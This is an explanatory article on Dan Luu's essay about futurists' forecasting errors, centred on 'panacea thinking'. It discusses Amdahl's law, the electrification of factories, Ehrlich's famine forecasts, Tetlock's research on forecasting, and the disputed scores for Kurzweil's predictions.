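# Panacea thinking: Dan Luu on futurists who expect one technology to change everything

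## What panacea thinking means and where the term comes from

Panacea thinking is the forecasting error of assuming that a favoured technology or method has no real limits and can solve any problem. The name comes from the old word for a medicine that cures every disease. Dan Luu, a software engineer and essayist, described the error in his September 2022 essay "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy". He thought it was one of several habits that had spoiled the predictions of well-known futurists, who make broad predictions about society and technology decades ahead.

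Luu had been reading people who try to work out what problems humanity will face in 10 to 50 years so that they can choose work that will matter then. Very few of them have been forecasting long enough to have a track record, so he evaluated methods instead, using older predictions to see which methods had worked. He took Wikipedia's list of futurists and looked for predictions old enough to grade. None of the futurists did well. For contrast, he added a few better forecasters from memory, and he concedes that this selection could bias the comparison.

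### Khan's term and Luu's definition

Luu credits the term to Waleed Khan, whom he also thanks for comments and discussion, so it may have come up while Luu was drafting. In panacea thinking, as Luu explains it, the forecaster assumes that a solution is "basically unboundedly great and can solve all problems". The forecaster overestimates both how good the solution is and how many problems it can solve, and the second assumption causes most of the errors.

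His main example is the computer. Many futurists writing up to the 1970s assumed that computers would solve any problem that required thought, computation or the allocation of resources, and that scarcity would stop mattering. Luu adds that futurists have treated "nanotechnology", "quantum" and "accelerating growth" the same way. For instance, the physicist Michio Kaku predicted in 1997 that the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics would not. Luu attributes the different predictions to the great weight Kaku gave to anything he regarded as a quantum effect.

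The favoured solution can be a method rather than a machine. Jacque Fresco, who published *Looking Forward* in 1969, expected people of the twenty-first century to apply the scientific method to every part of life and so end the unhappiness caused by bad political and social structures. He also assumed that operant conditioning, the training of behaviour by reward and punishment, could rid society of social problems. Luu complains that mechanisms of this kind are indistinguishable from magic because they solve any problem a reader can imagine.

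Luu counters the claim about computers with an example from housing. The 2008 crash left the construction industry short of workers, and by his account the workforce had only just returned to historical levels when the covid pandemic began. Computers were fast and cheap throughout, but they neither prevented nor fixed the shortage, because a lack of computation had not caused it. Luu gives no figures, and the example is more an illustration than evidence. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all problems, and early futurists expected computers to remove exactly this sort of resource shortage. The example would not apply to a robot that could frame a house, since the robot would supply the missing labour.

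### Why a powerful tool can change little

A formula from computer engineering, which Luu does not use, makes the general mechanism plain. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain in speed for a whole job when only part of the job gets faster. Let the job take one unit of time, and let a new tool speed up a share f of it by a factor of s. That share now takes f/s. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as it did before. The new total is the sum of the two, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

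speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose, for illustration, that design, scheduling and paperwork make up a fifth of the time it takes to build a house, and that software does all of it a hundred times faster. Then f is 0.2 and s is 100, the new total is 0.8 + 0.002 of the original time, and the house goes up about 1.25 times as fast. Even if s were infinite, the speed would increase by only another quarter of one percent or so, because the other four fifths of the work have become the bottleneck, the input that limits the result however much the others improve. To double the speed of a job, a tool has to speed up work that takes at least half of the job's original time.

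In these terms, panacea thinking means focusing on s and assuming, without saying so, that f is 1. This is tempting because s is often impressive and easy to plot, while estimating f requires knowing how houses get built.

However, the formula treats the job as fixed. People reorganise work around a new tool, sometimes over decades, and f can grow as they do. Someone who calculates f from how people work today can therefore be too pessimistic.

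### The other errors on Luu's list

Luu lists six other common errors, and since the same futurists often made several at once, they are easy to run together.

Panacea thinking is most closely related to what Luu calls pushing a big idea, in which a forecaster applies one favoured theme, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), to every question. A panacea usually serves as a big idea, but many big ideas are not panaceas. One of Luu's examples is the belief that environmental doomsday is coming and that conservation will pervade everything. A forecaster can apply this belief to any question about the future, but it offers no solutions.

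Cocktail party understanding means knowing a subject's buzzwords but not how it works. Someone with only this understanding can still make a modest forecast, and even a correct one. Patrick Dixon, who wrote the 1998 book *Futurewise*, predicted that people serious about their data would back it up online to computers in other cities. His reason was that copying a hard disk would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. But Zip drives, which held 100 megabytes per disk, were already common, and tape backup existed too. Luu thinks people switched to online backup because it was more convenient.

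Dixon was also too certain about a trend. He was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, and he concluded that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He extended the trend past the point where anybody wanted more lines, but he didn't suppose that phone lines would solve anything. In *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter was at first annoyed that Luu blamed futurists for being too sure and also refused to grade anything they said "may" happen. On reflection, the commenter decided that the two points were mostly unrelated. A grader can't check a bare "may", but an unsure forecaster can state probabilities, which a grader can check across many forecasts.

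Seeing only the upside is another separate mistake, because a person can make it about a technology with obvious limits. Just-in-time delivery, for example, cuts stock and waste by having parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them. A forecaster who expected only those savings, but overlooked how fragile the technique makes supply chains, would have failed to predict the shortages of 2020 to 2022.

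Fresco is Luu's main example of starting from assumptions without evidence. Fresco held that one can predict the future from the values people will have, and then assumed that people would share his own values. Anyone could reason this way without mentioning technology. To illustrate not learning from mistakes, Luu imagines a futurist who makes 500 predictions, gets 20 right and advertises the 20. Even if all 500 were cautious and well informed, the futurist would still have ignored the information in the 480 failures.

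The errors are therefore distinct in principle, but they mostly occur together in Luu's material. He names panacea thinking in his summaries of three of the eight futurists he assessed (Kaku, Fresco and the inventor Ray Kurzweil). For Kurzweil, he also lists a reliance on exponential progress, cocktail party understanding and "rounding up", his term for reading data more favourably than they warrant to fit a conclusion. He does not try to work out how much of the failure each habit explains, and probably could not with so few people.

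Outside this debate, Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024) describe a similar habit in *How to Think about Progress*. They define "horizon bias" as the belief that if people can imagine achieving something with technology, it must be close at hand. Horizon bias is about how soon a technology will succeed, rather than how many problems it will solve, which is the concern of panacea thinking. By their account, cancer researchers in the early 1970s expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. The researchers could hold that belief without thinking chemotherapy was good for anything else.

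### Electricity: affecting everything and solving everything

Some technologies do spread almost everywhere, so a useful definition of panacea thinking can't condemn every forecast of wide influence. Electricity is the obvious example, though it took decades to spread through American factories. The economic historian Paul David had argued since about 1990 that the electric dynamo was a good guide to what computers would do for productivity, and *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives the dates. Edison opened central generating stations for lighting in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still accounted for well under half of one percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The electrified share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it did not pass one half until the 1920s.

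The delay had a mechanical cause, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify swapped the engine for a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The larger gains came once manufacturers gave machines their own motors and reorganised their factories. Output per man-hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year afterwards. David found that the spread of motors on individual machines was strongly associated with the productivity surge of the 1920s.

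Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job, so applying it here would have given the wrong answer. In 1895 the motor improved one end of an old system, but by 1929 owners had rebuilt much of the system around it. A forecaster who said in 1890 that electricity would transform manufacturing was right, though the change took decades. David calls expecting such a change too soon "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of middle age, because the forecaster sees the distant future clearly but the nearby obstacles poorly.

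Other forecasts about electricity failed for a different reason. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* gathers several from the 1920s. The most useful is a 1925 message from Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, to the state's General Assembly. His prediction that electric service would enter the daily life of every American at every moment, from the cradle to the grave, was excellent. But he also predicted, wrongly, that electric power would reverse the concentration of industry, mass factory labour and the growth of slum cities. People with a stake in the cities put electricity to their own uses. Lifts and indoor lighting made high-rise buildings practical, and electric railways and subways brought in still more workers.

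Pinchot's two predictions illustrate the distinction that the definition needs, between affecting everything and solving everything. A technology affects everything if it speeds up or improves some share, f, of nearly every job. To solve everything, it needs an f of 1 for every job. Electricity met the first condition but came nowhere near the second, because how crowded cities were depended on where owners wanted their factories and on who controlled the land and the power lines.

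Pinchot is an imperfect example of panacea thinking, because he warned that a private monopoly might seize the grid and said the benefits depended on legislation. Pennsylvania never carried out his plan for giant power stations at the coal mines, so a defender could say that his forecast was never fairly tested. Henry Ford did try something similar, moving the manufacture of some car parts to small water-powered village factories near Detroit, one of which employed 350 men making valves. The village factories would probably have shown a loss in a full accounting.

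### Ehrlich and the pessimistic version

Panacea thinking also has a pessimistic counterpart. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne wrote *The Population Bomb*, which opens by saying that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Ehrlich accepted that growing more food could save many lives, but said it would be only "a stay of execution" without population control.

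The famines of that decade were terrible, but they killed far fewer people than the hundreds of millions forecast. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) puts excess deaths at 1.5 million in Bangladesh in 1974 and 1.21 million in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979. Such counts are rough. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) warns that the worst emergencies are the hardest to measure, and the main dataset leaves out famines that killed fewer than 100,000 people. But the undercount would have to be enormous for the forecast to be right. *Historic Famines* also lists causes other than population growth. Bangladesh had floods, the legacy of civil war and an American cut-off of food aid, while Cambodia's famine resulted from the policies of the Khmer Rouge, including enforced starvation. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, likewise faults Ehrlich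 for stressing population growth at the expense of other factors.

Ehrlich's reasoning resembles panacea thinking because he gave too little weight to whatever might limit a problem, much as an optimist like Fresco ignores whatever might limit a remedy. He was also slow to learn from the result. Luu reports that Ehrlich changed "1970s" in the opening to "1970s and 1980s", published a still darker book in 1990, and later denied having made predictions at all. Ehrlich died in 2026. When Luu wrote in 2022, he still maintained that the original book had been fundamentally correct.

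Luu concludes that turning panacea thinking into pessimism, which he calls "swapping the sign bit," does not make predictions more accurate. He has less evidence for this than for his case against the optimists. He describes his look at well-known pessimists as quick and informal. Many of them had been too vague to score, and he gives none of them grades.

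## The futurists Luu graded and what their records show

Luu read the optimists much more closely than the pessimists. He used Wikipedia's list so that he would not be choosing the futurists himself, and he excluded six of the people on it. Stephen Hawking's predictions, for example, were too far in the future to grade, and for others Luu could not easily find any predictions. He graded the remaining eight himself, counting a prediction as correct only if every part of it came true as written and by its date.

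| Futurist | What Luu graded | Score | What Luu says the futurist relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 4 of 59 (7%) | Exponential progress, rounding up, panacea thinking, cocktail party understanding |
| Michio Kaku | *Visions* (1997), from the start to about the middle | 3% | Panacea thinking about "quantum", computers and biotechnology; exponential progress |
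| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998), introduction and first chapter | 8 of 79 (10%) | Extending existing trends, exponential progress, a sharp break at the millennium |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | No count; none right among those due | Panacea thinking about human nature, science and computers; certainty that others would share his values |
| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | 0%, but too few to rate | Cocktail party understanding |
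| Gerard O'Neill | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* | About 0%, but few were due | Doing the opposite of earlier futurists, rounding up, cocktail party understanding |
| John Naisbitt | Part of *Megatrends* | Too vague to score | Trends in local newspapers |
| Alvin Toffler | Part of *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague to score | Exponential progress, cocktail party understanding |

Only three of the eight futurists have a usable number, which is normal for this kind of material. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasting exercises in *How feasible is long range forecasting* and found it hard to learn much from them, because the forecasts were often too imprecise to judge and the forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

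The three numbers also come from small and uneven samples. Luu gave Kaku half credit for one prediction and says full credit would raise the score from 3 to 6 percent, which implies that the half credit was Kaku's entire score, out of roughly 17 predictions. Dixon's total depended on what Luu thought worth counting. Luu refused to score Dixon's forecast that mainstream television would lose prime-time viewers, calling it "extremely boring" because it was already happening. But he gave Dixon a point for predicting the growth of discount brokerages, which he also called extremely boring and already under way. Dixon had only eight hits, so a few decisions like these could change his percentage noticeably.

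### Kurzweil and the extra half year

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast shows his method best, but it isn't counted in his score of 4 out of 59 because Wikipedia's list omits it. (The list also omits at least one success, his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000.) In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that most of his readers would probably live to see the Singularity, his name for technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days per year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks per year in the nineteenth. He put the gain in 2001 at "almost a half a year every year" and predicted that within ten years it would exceed a year every year.

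Kurzweil meant remaining life expectancy. If that grows by at least one year for each year that passes, a person's expected date of death never gets any closer. Luu therefore reads the passage as a prediction of unbounded life expectancy by 2011.

Luu checked the starting figure and found that life expectancy had been rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, but only 0.1 in longer-lived groups. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by removing causes of early death, so it is weak evidence of how long people can live once those causes are gone.

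A small change in the starting figure makes a large difference to the date. Kurzweil did not show his calculation, but elsewhere in the essay he said that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade, and one doubling takes half a year to a full year in exactly ten years. In general, a gain of g years per year needs log₂(1/g) doublings to reach one:

- from 0.5, 1 doubling, or 10 years
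- from 0.3, about 1.7 doublings, or 17 years
- from 0.2, about 2.3 doublings, or 23 years
- from 0.1, about 3.3 doublings, or 33 years

So even someone who accepted the doubling and started from the American figures should have expected the threshold in the 2020s or 2030s. There was also little reason to accept the doubling. Luu points out that life expectancy had grown roughly in a straight line since 1950, with some slowing, and that anyone could have seen this on a graph in 2001.

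Most of this is rounding up and faith in exponential curves. The panacea thinking is in how Kurzweil expected the gains to happen. He named genomics, drug design, the cloning of organs and a few other fields, but in that passage he did not ask which causes of death each would remove or what people would die of instead. He also argued that when a method exhausts its potential, a "paradigm shift" brings in a new one and exponential growth continues. For instance, he accepted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but he expected another kind of computing to take over. A forecaster who reasons this way can admit that every technology has limits and still assume that technology as a whole has none.

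Luu complains that Kurzweil kept using the method after it failed, and that he postponed the date for unbounded life expectancy by more than one year per year. By 2016 the date was 2029, 18 years later than the date he had given 15 years earlier. Kurzweil's later book puts it at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. In the same book, he predicts that 3-D printing will end housing shortages by the late 2020s. Luu had used a similar example to argue against panacea thinking two years before the book came out.

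### Kaku and the end of silicon

Kaku should have been in a better position to predict accurately. He is a physicist, he had interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years, and in *Visions* he called some of Kurzweil's predictions preposterous. He also saw that silicon chips would run into physical limits, which most of the other futurists ignored.

Kaku was wrong about when progress in silicon chips would slow and what would follow. Luu reports that he expected the price of a microprocessor to fall from ten cents in 2000 to a tenth of a cent in 2020, as cheap as scrap paper. After that, Kaku thought, quantum effects would end the age of silicon, and further progress would require computers that used light, molecules, DNA or quantum states. Improvement slowed long before 2020 and did not stop that year. Kaku also thought chipmakers would have to replace ultraviolet light with X-rays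 or electrons to print features smaller than 100 nanometres, but they now use extreme ultraviolet light for chips of the 5-nanometre generation.

Luu's label fits part of this. Luu counts Kaku's preference for fibre optics over the microprocessor as part of "a lot of mysticism around quantum-ness" in the book. But the prediction about new kinds of computers could also be an ordinary mistake about timing, since Luu allows that some of them may become critical later. A forecaster can expect a replacement technology twenty or thirty years too early without assuming that it can do everything.

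Kaku's other large miss was his prediction that commodity prices would fall 60 percent between 1997 and 2020, as knowledge replaced raw materials as the source of wealth and electronic markets linked the world. The commodity index that Luu checked was higher in 2020 than in 1997. This mistake had little to do with quantum physics and was closer to earlier futurists' mistakes about computers and scarcity.

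### Fresco's society without prices

Fresco is the clearest example of panacea thinking among the eight. In *Looking Forward*, a giant computer complex called Corcen runs production, transport and communication. Nobody needs money, and nothing has a price. Laws against murder are also unnecessary, because people have identified and removed whatever conditioned them to kill.

Fresco offered readers the prospect of a tax-free income of $100,000 a year for life, about $800,000 in 2022 dollars by Luu's conversion, in return for working three hours a day, one day a week, for five years, with six months' holiday each year. He thought the United States could probably achieve this in ten years, by 1979, if it applied everything it already knew about automation and computers, but he also said that it probably wouldn't happen so fast. Because the claim was conditional, the failure to reach this goal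 by 1979 isn't enough to prove it wrong.

Fresco's reasoning is easier to judge. He argued that once machines did all the work, goods such as T-shirts would cost so little that they would be free. But a T-shirt also takes cotton, land, water and energy, and people would still compete for these. Automating farms and power stations would lower the cost further, but it would not create more land. Fresco treated labour as the only real bottleneck and assumed that computers would remove it, which in Amdahl's law means setting f, the fraction of the work that gets faster, to 1.

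Fresco has no score, which makes the effect of panacea thinking harder to measure. Luu saw no accurate prediction among those whose dates had passed, but he gives no count, and most of the book is about a society still decades away.

### The people who predicted better

Luu added some better forecasters for contrast, including Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and later joined Google. In 2004 Yegge published nine gradable predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scores them 4.5 out of 9 as written, or 7 or 8 with credit for getting the direction right. Yegge thought people had been too generous with him.

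The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He states precise terms and mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims, so he often has the safe side. He has also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Betting this way is good for catching bad predictions, but as Luu says, it would never identify a big change until it was already very likely.

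Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s made much more ambitious forecasts. In internal memos that became public through the case against the company, Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and others foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and they worked out how Microsoft might lose its position as a result. The memos contain no timelines, so Luu cannot score them in the same way, but he rates their general vision about as accurate as Yegge's.

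Luu attributes the success of Yegge and the Microsoft executives to deep knowledge of their field, good information from inside their companies and a habit of examining their own mistakes. But Luu chose them from memory, and people tend to remember forecasters who turned out to be right. He has a partial answer for Yegge, who continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him.

But a sample of successes cannot show how often people with the same advantages fail. Luu's examples suggest that they fail fairly often. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Gates, had equally good information, but he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. Luu also mentions a competitor that knew as much as Google about deep learning and still missed its importance for years.

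The comparison is also uneven because Yegge wrote about his own industry and looked only a few years ahead, while O'Neill wrote about 2081. Luu replies that the futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50 percent accurate either. This is plausible, given how many of Dixon's dates fell between 2000 and 2010, but Luu does not publish separate scores for short-range and long-range predictions.

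### Tetlock's hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has much better evidence that people with one big idea forecast badly. Over about two decades he collected predictions from 284 experts in politics, economics, journalism and related fields, who answered questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. They made about 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the number as more than 82,000, probably because it counts the probability for each possible answer separately. Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner describe the results in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

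The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock named the two styles after an ancient Greek line about the fox, who knows many things, and the hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool in many domains and often called outcomes certain or impossible, while foxes used many tools and were much less confident. Hedgehogs predicted less accurately than random guessing. Foxes beat it and sometimes beat the simple rule as well, though not by much. Formal statistical models did better than either group.

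Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, found that hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, although they occasionally got a remote one right, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia. He also found that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, which fits Luu's informal impression that gloomy futurists were no more accurate than cheerful ones.

Luu says he avoided other people's evaluations until he had written 98 percent of his essay, and then found that he mostly agreed with Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*. The agreement is encouraging, but the two men studied different things. Tetlock chose the questions, so every expert had to give a checkable answer. He also had a baseline, since a person who knows nothing can give each of three outcomes a probability of one third. Luu's futurists chose their own subjects, and no one knows what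 share of such predictions would come true by luck. A score of 7 percent would be impressive if every prediction were wildly unlikely. Luu answers that Kurzweil's hits were mostly dull ones, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how many hits to expect from luck alone.

Luu and Tetlock also seem to disagree about expertise. Luu's successful predictors knew their fields deeply, and he attributes the difference to Tetlock's subjects generally forecasting outside their own. That may be true of the volunteers in Tetlock's later tournaments, but the experts in the original study answered questions both inside and outside their fields. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book about that study, reports that subject knowledge increased the experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

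Whether expertise improves a forecast may depend on what is being forecast. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Luu's examples of success come from computing, where he thinks it is often enough to judge whether a trend will continue. He considers that easier than predicting something like the Arab Spring.

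The economist John Cochrane defends hedgehogs. According to Tetlock and Gardner in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that hedgehogs understand causes well and are good at conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first. Tetlock's exercises did not measure this skill. Fresco's claim about 1979 had the same conditional form, though his account of the causes was poor.

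A hedgehog is not the same as a panacea thinker. Tetlock's examples of a grand theory include Marxism and libertarianism, and a person can use either to explain everything without believing that one tool will fix everything. His results support Luu's warning about big ideas, but they provide much less evidence about the specific mistake of thinking a solution has no limits.

### Did panacea thinking cause the failures?

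The five futurists to whom Luu does not apply the label also did badly, often for quite different reasons, which suggests that panacea thinking was not the main cause of the bad predictions. Fuller predicted that people would travel by radio, reasoning that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. O'Neill thought earlier futurists had underestimated spaceflight, so he expected many space colonies by about 2010. Toffler, according to Luu, tended to pick out trends just as they were about to stop.

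Dixon is the only one of the five with a usable score, and at 10 percent he is ahead of Kurzweil at 7 percent. The gap is too small to mean anything, since chance would produce one at least this large about half the time if both men were equally accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 16 percent for Kurzweil and from about 5 to 19 percent for Dixon. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each prediction as independent. At least four entries on Kurzweil's list concern self-driving cars or the roads for them, and these tended to fail together. Luu also gives an alternative total for Kurzweil of 7 out of 62, which includes some predictions Luu had left out as doubtful. That is 11 percent, which puts Kurzweil ahead of Dixon.

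Reliance on exponential progress fits the scores at least as well as panacea thinking does. Luu lists it for Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, the only futurists with usable scores, and Toffler relied on it too. We can't separate the two habits by looking only at people who had one of them, because Kurzweil and Kaku had both and Dixon is the only scored futurist who had just one.

Muehlhauser suggests another explanation in *Futurism's Track Record*. After reading many old predictions, he has the impression that futurists predict fairly well what will be technically possible, but expect it too soon and are poor at foreseeing social effects or which products people will want. If he is right, much of what Luu calls panacea thinking may be the usual difficulty of predicting when an invention will arrive and how people will use it. Muehlhauser presents these as impressions, not a systematic survey, so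 they are no firmer than Luu's labels.

Luu assigned both the grades and the labels, and he knew how the predictions had turned out. A bold claim about computers that looks like panacea thinking after it fails might have looked like foresight if it had succeeded. A proper test of the idea would need one group of readers to label the reasoning in old predictions without knowing the results, and a different group to grade the outcomes. It would also need forecasters who made only one of the errors, and Luu's eight include very few of those.

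The futurists' individual arguments are stronger evidence against panacea thinking than their scores are. Fresco's argument for free T-shirts fails because he forgot about land and cotton, which a reader could have noticed in 1969. Across all eight futurists, though, the evidence supports a cluster of bad habits as the cause of the failed predictions better than it supports any single habit. Luu's main conclusion doesn't depend on panacea thinking either. He calls the essay a kind of negative result in favour of a "very boring idea", that people who make predictions about subjects they don't understand will not get very far.

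## The dispute over how to grade Kurzweil's predictions

Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent, while Kurzweil puts it at 86 percent. The scores differ partly because the two men graded different lists of predictions and partly because they disagreed about what counts as correct. Most other graders have scored him somewhere in between.

### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86 percent. The "essentially correct" predictions were ones he thought were only a few years away. He considered it fair to count them because the book had made predictions for decades, not for particular years.

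Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, helped spread the 86 percent figure. Luu quotes him as saying that the late predictions were off by "a year or two". Kurzweil later gave a smaller margin, telling the podcast network TWiT that 86 percent had been correct "within one year". Diamandis still used the figure after ChatGPT was released, in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*.

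Diamandis supported the figure by citing Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list. But it differs from the list Kurzweil had graded. It is shorter, it paraphrases him, and more than half of its entries are about 2019.

Some predictions appear on both lists in similar words, but the two men graded them differently. Kurzweil predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes. He counted this as correct because companies were selling such displays and some US Army units used them. He also pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Luu rejected the matching entry, on displays built into eyeglasses. Pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so he thought a few specialised uses ten years later proved nothing.

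Kurzweil also graded himself leniently on predictions that something would be common. He counted his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true, partly because people pinned iPods to their blouses. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* objects that soft definitions like this leave very little to predict. In 2005, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones and other pocket devices count as a disappearance, computers had already disappeared when he said it.

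Other futurists give themselves high marks too. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, one futurist reports that 66 percent of a set of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2025 were correct and another 22 percent essentially correct. Luu mentions a futurist who gave himself 5 out of 10, while most commenters on the forum Hacker News gave him 0 or 1.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted graders with no stake in the result. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine people gave 531 verdicts, of which 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, with 30 percent of its verdicts true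 or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) give the second group less weight because its grading was neither blinded nor randomised.

Credit for predictions that came true late explains little of the difference between the 86 percent Kurzweil gave himself and the 42 percent he got from Armstrong's nine volunteers. The volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and Kurzweil would still have scored 78 percent without the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct." Most of the difference must come from how people read the wording and what they knew about the technology. For example, one commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that Kurzweil used "common" to mean that a product was on sale.

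Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless called 42 percent impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that people would harvest unused computing power on the Internet to create virtual supercomputers. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that it is hard to tell in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. They thought much less of Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested to them that he made poor use of feedback, a complaint Luu also makes.

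Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, also from the 1999 book. This time 34 people took part, and Kurzweil did much worse. About half of the verdicts were "false", and only 24 percent were true or weakly true. Five statements got a "false" from every grader who judged them, and most of these were about virtual reality or lifelike three-dimensional calls.

### Pooled verdicts and the share of true predictions

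Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used Armstrong's studies in a broader defence of futurists, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu objects that Karnofsky treated the share of "true" verdicts in the 2020 study, 12 percent, as the share of predictions that were true.

The share of verdicts that are "true" can differ greatly from the share of predictions that most judges consider true. Suppose ten people judge ten predictions and 10 percent of their verdicts are "true". They may all have agreed that one prediction was true and the other nine were not. Or one person may have judged each prediction true while the other nine disagreed, so the majority rejected all ten.

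Luu preferred to average the scores for each prediction and round to the nearest whole number. By this rule only 3 of the 105 predictions were true and 32 were false. A reader who replied to Luu on LessWrong recounted the data in several ways, after removing nine graders who had left many gaps:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average score below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
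| Median score of 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Average score below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common score of 1 | 14 | 13% |

The average is a demanding test because a few dissenters can make a prediction fail despite a large majority in its favor. If 29 of 34 people score a prediction as 1 and the other five score it as 5, the average is about 1.6, and the prediction fails. But Luu applied an equally demanding test for falsehood, and ten times as many predictions met that one.

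Luu is right that pooled verdicts do not measure the share of true predictions. The mistake made little difference here, since using the most common verdict on each prediction gives 13 percent, almost the same as Karnofsky's 12. Luu also complains that graders skipped questions. In 2020 they gave more than four fifths of the possible verdicts, and removing the people who skipped the most left the counts unchanged. In 2013 the nine volunteers gave only about a third, but averaging by volunteer instead of by verdict moved the result by only about one percentage point.

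These numbers roughly account for the gap between 86 and 7 percent. When outsiders grade the predictions for 2009, the score falls to 42 percent, or to 30 percent with the harsher group. For the 2019 predictions it falls to 24 percent, and to between 3 and 13 percent if a prediction counts only when the graders as a group call it true, not just weakly true. Luu's 7 percent is within that range, even though he worked alone and from a different list.

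### Strict grading and its side effects

Luu's strict grading fails a prediction if any part of it is false, and it counts a near miss as a miss. He also leaves out statements that something "may" happen. The first rule has the largest side effects. If a forecaster makes predictions with three independent parts, each with a 70 percent chance of coming true, the forecaster would score 70 percent on average if a grader marked the parts separately, but only 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) if the grader marked them together. The gap is smaller when the parts tend to succeed or fail together, as they often do.

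The Kurzweil data show this effect. The 2020 graders gave their second-best average score to his prediction that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption but that privacy would remain a major political issue. Wikipedia's list combines what is plainly the same forecast with the claim that public places and workplaces would be under surveillance everywhere, and Luu marked the whole entry wrong.

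Luu also rejected the prediction that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019, because the word "and" required both to be. Genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection, never became very important, but neural networks did. By Luu's account, it was obvious inside Google by 2012 that they justified a billion-dollar investment. Someone who had acted on the neural network half of the prediction in 1999 would have done very well, and a score of zero doesn't reflect that.

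Splitting predictions has the opposite problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but wondered why Kurzweil should get a point for predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional.

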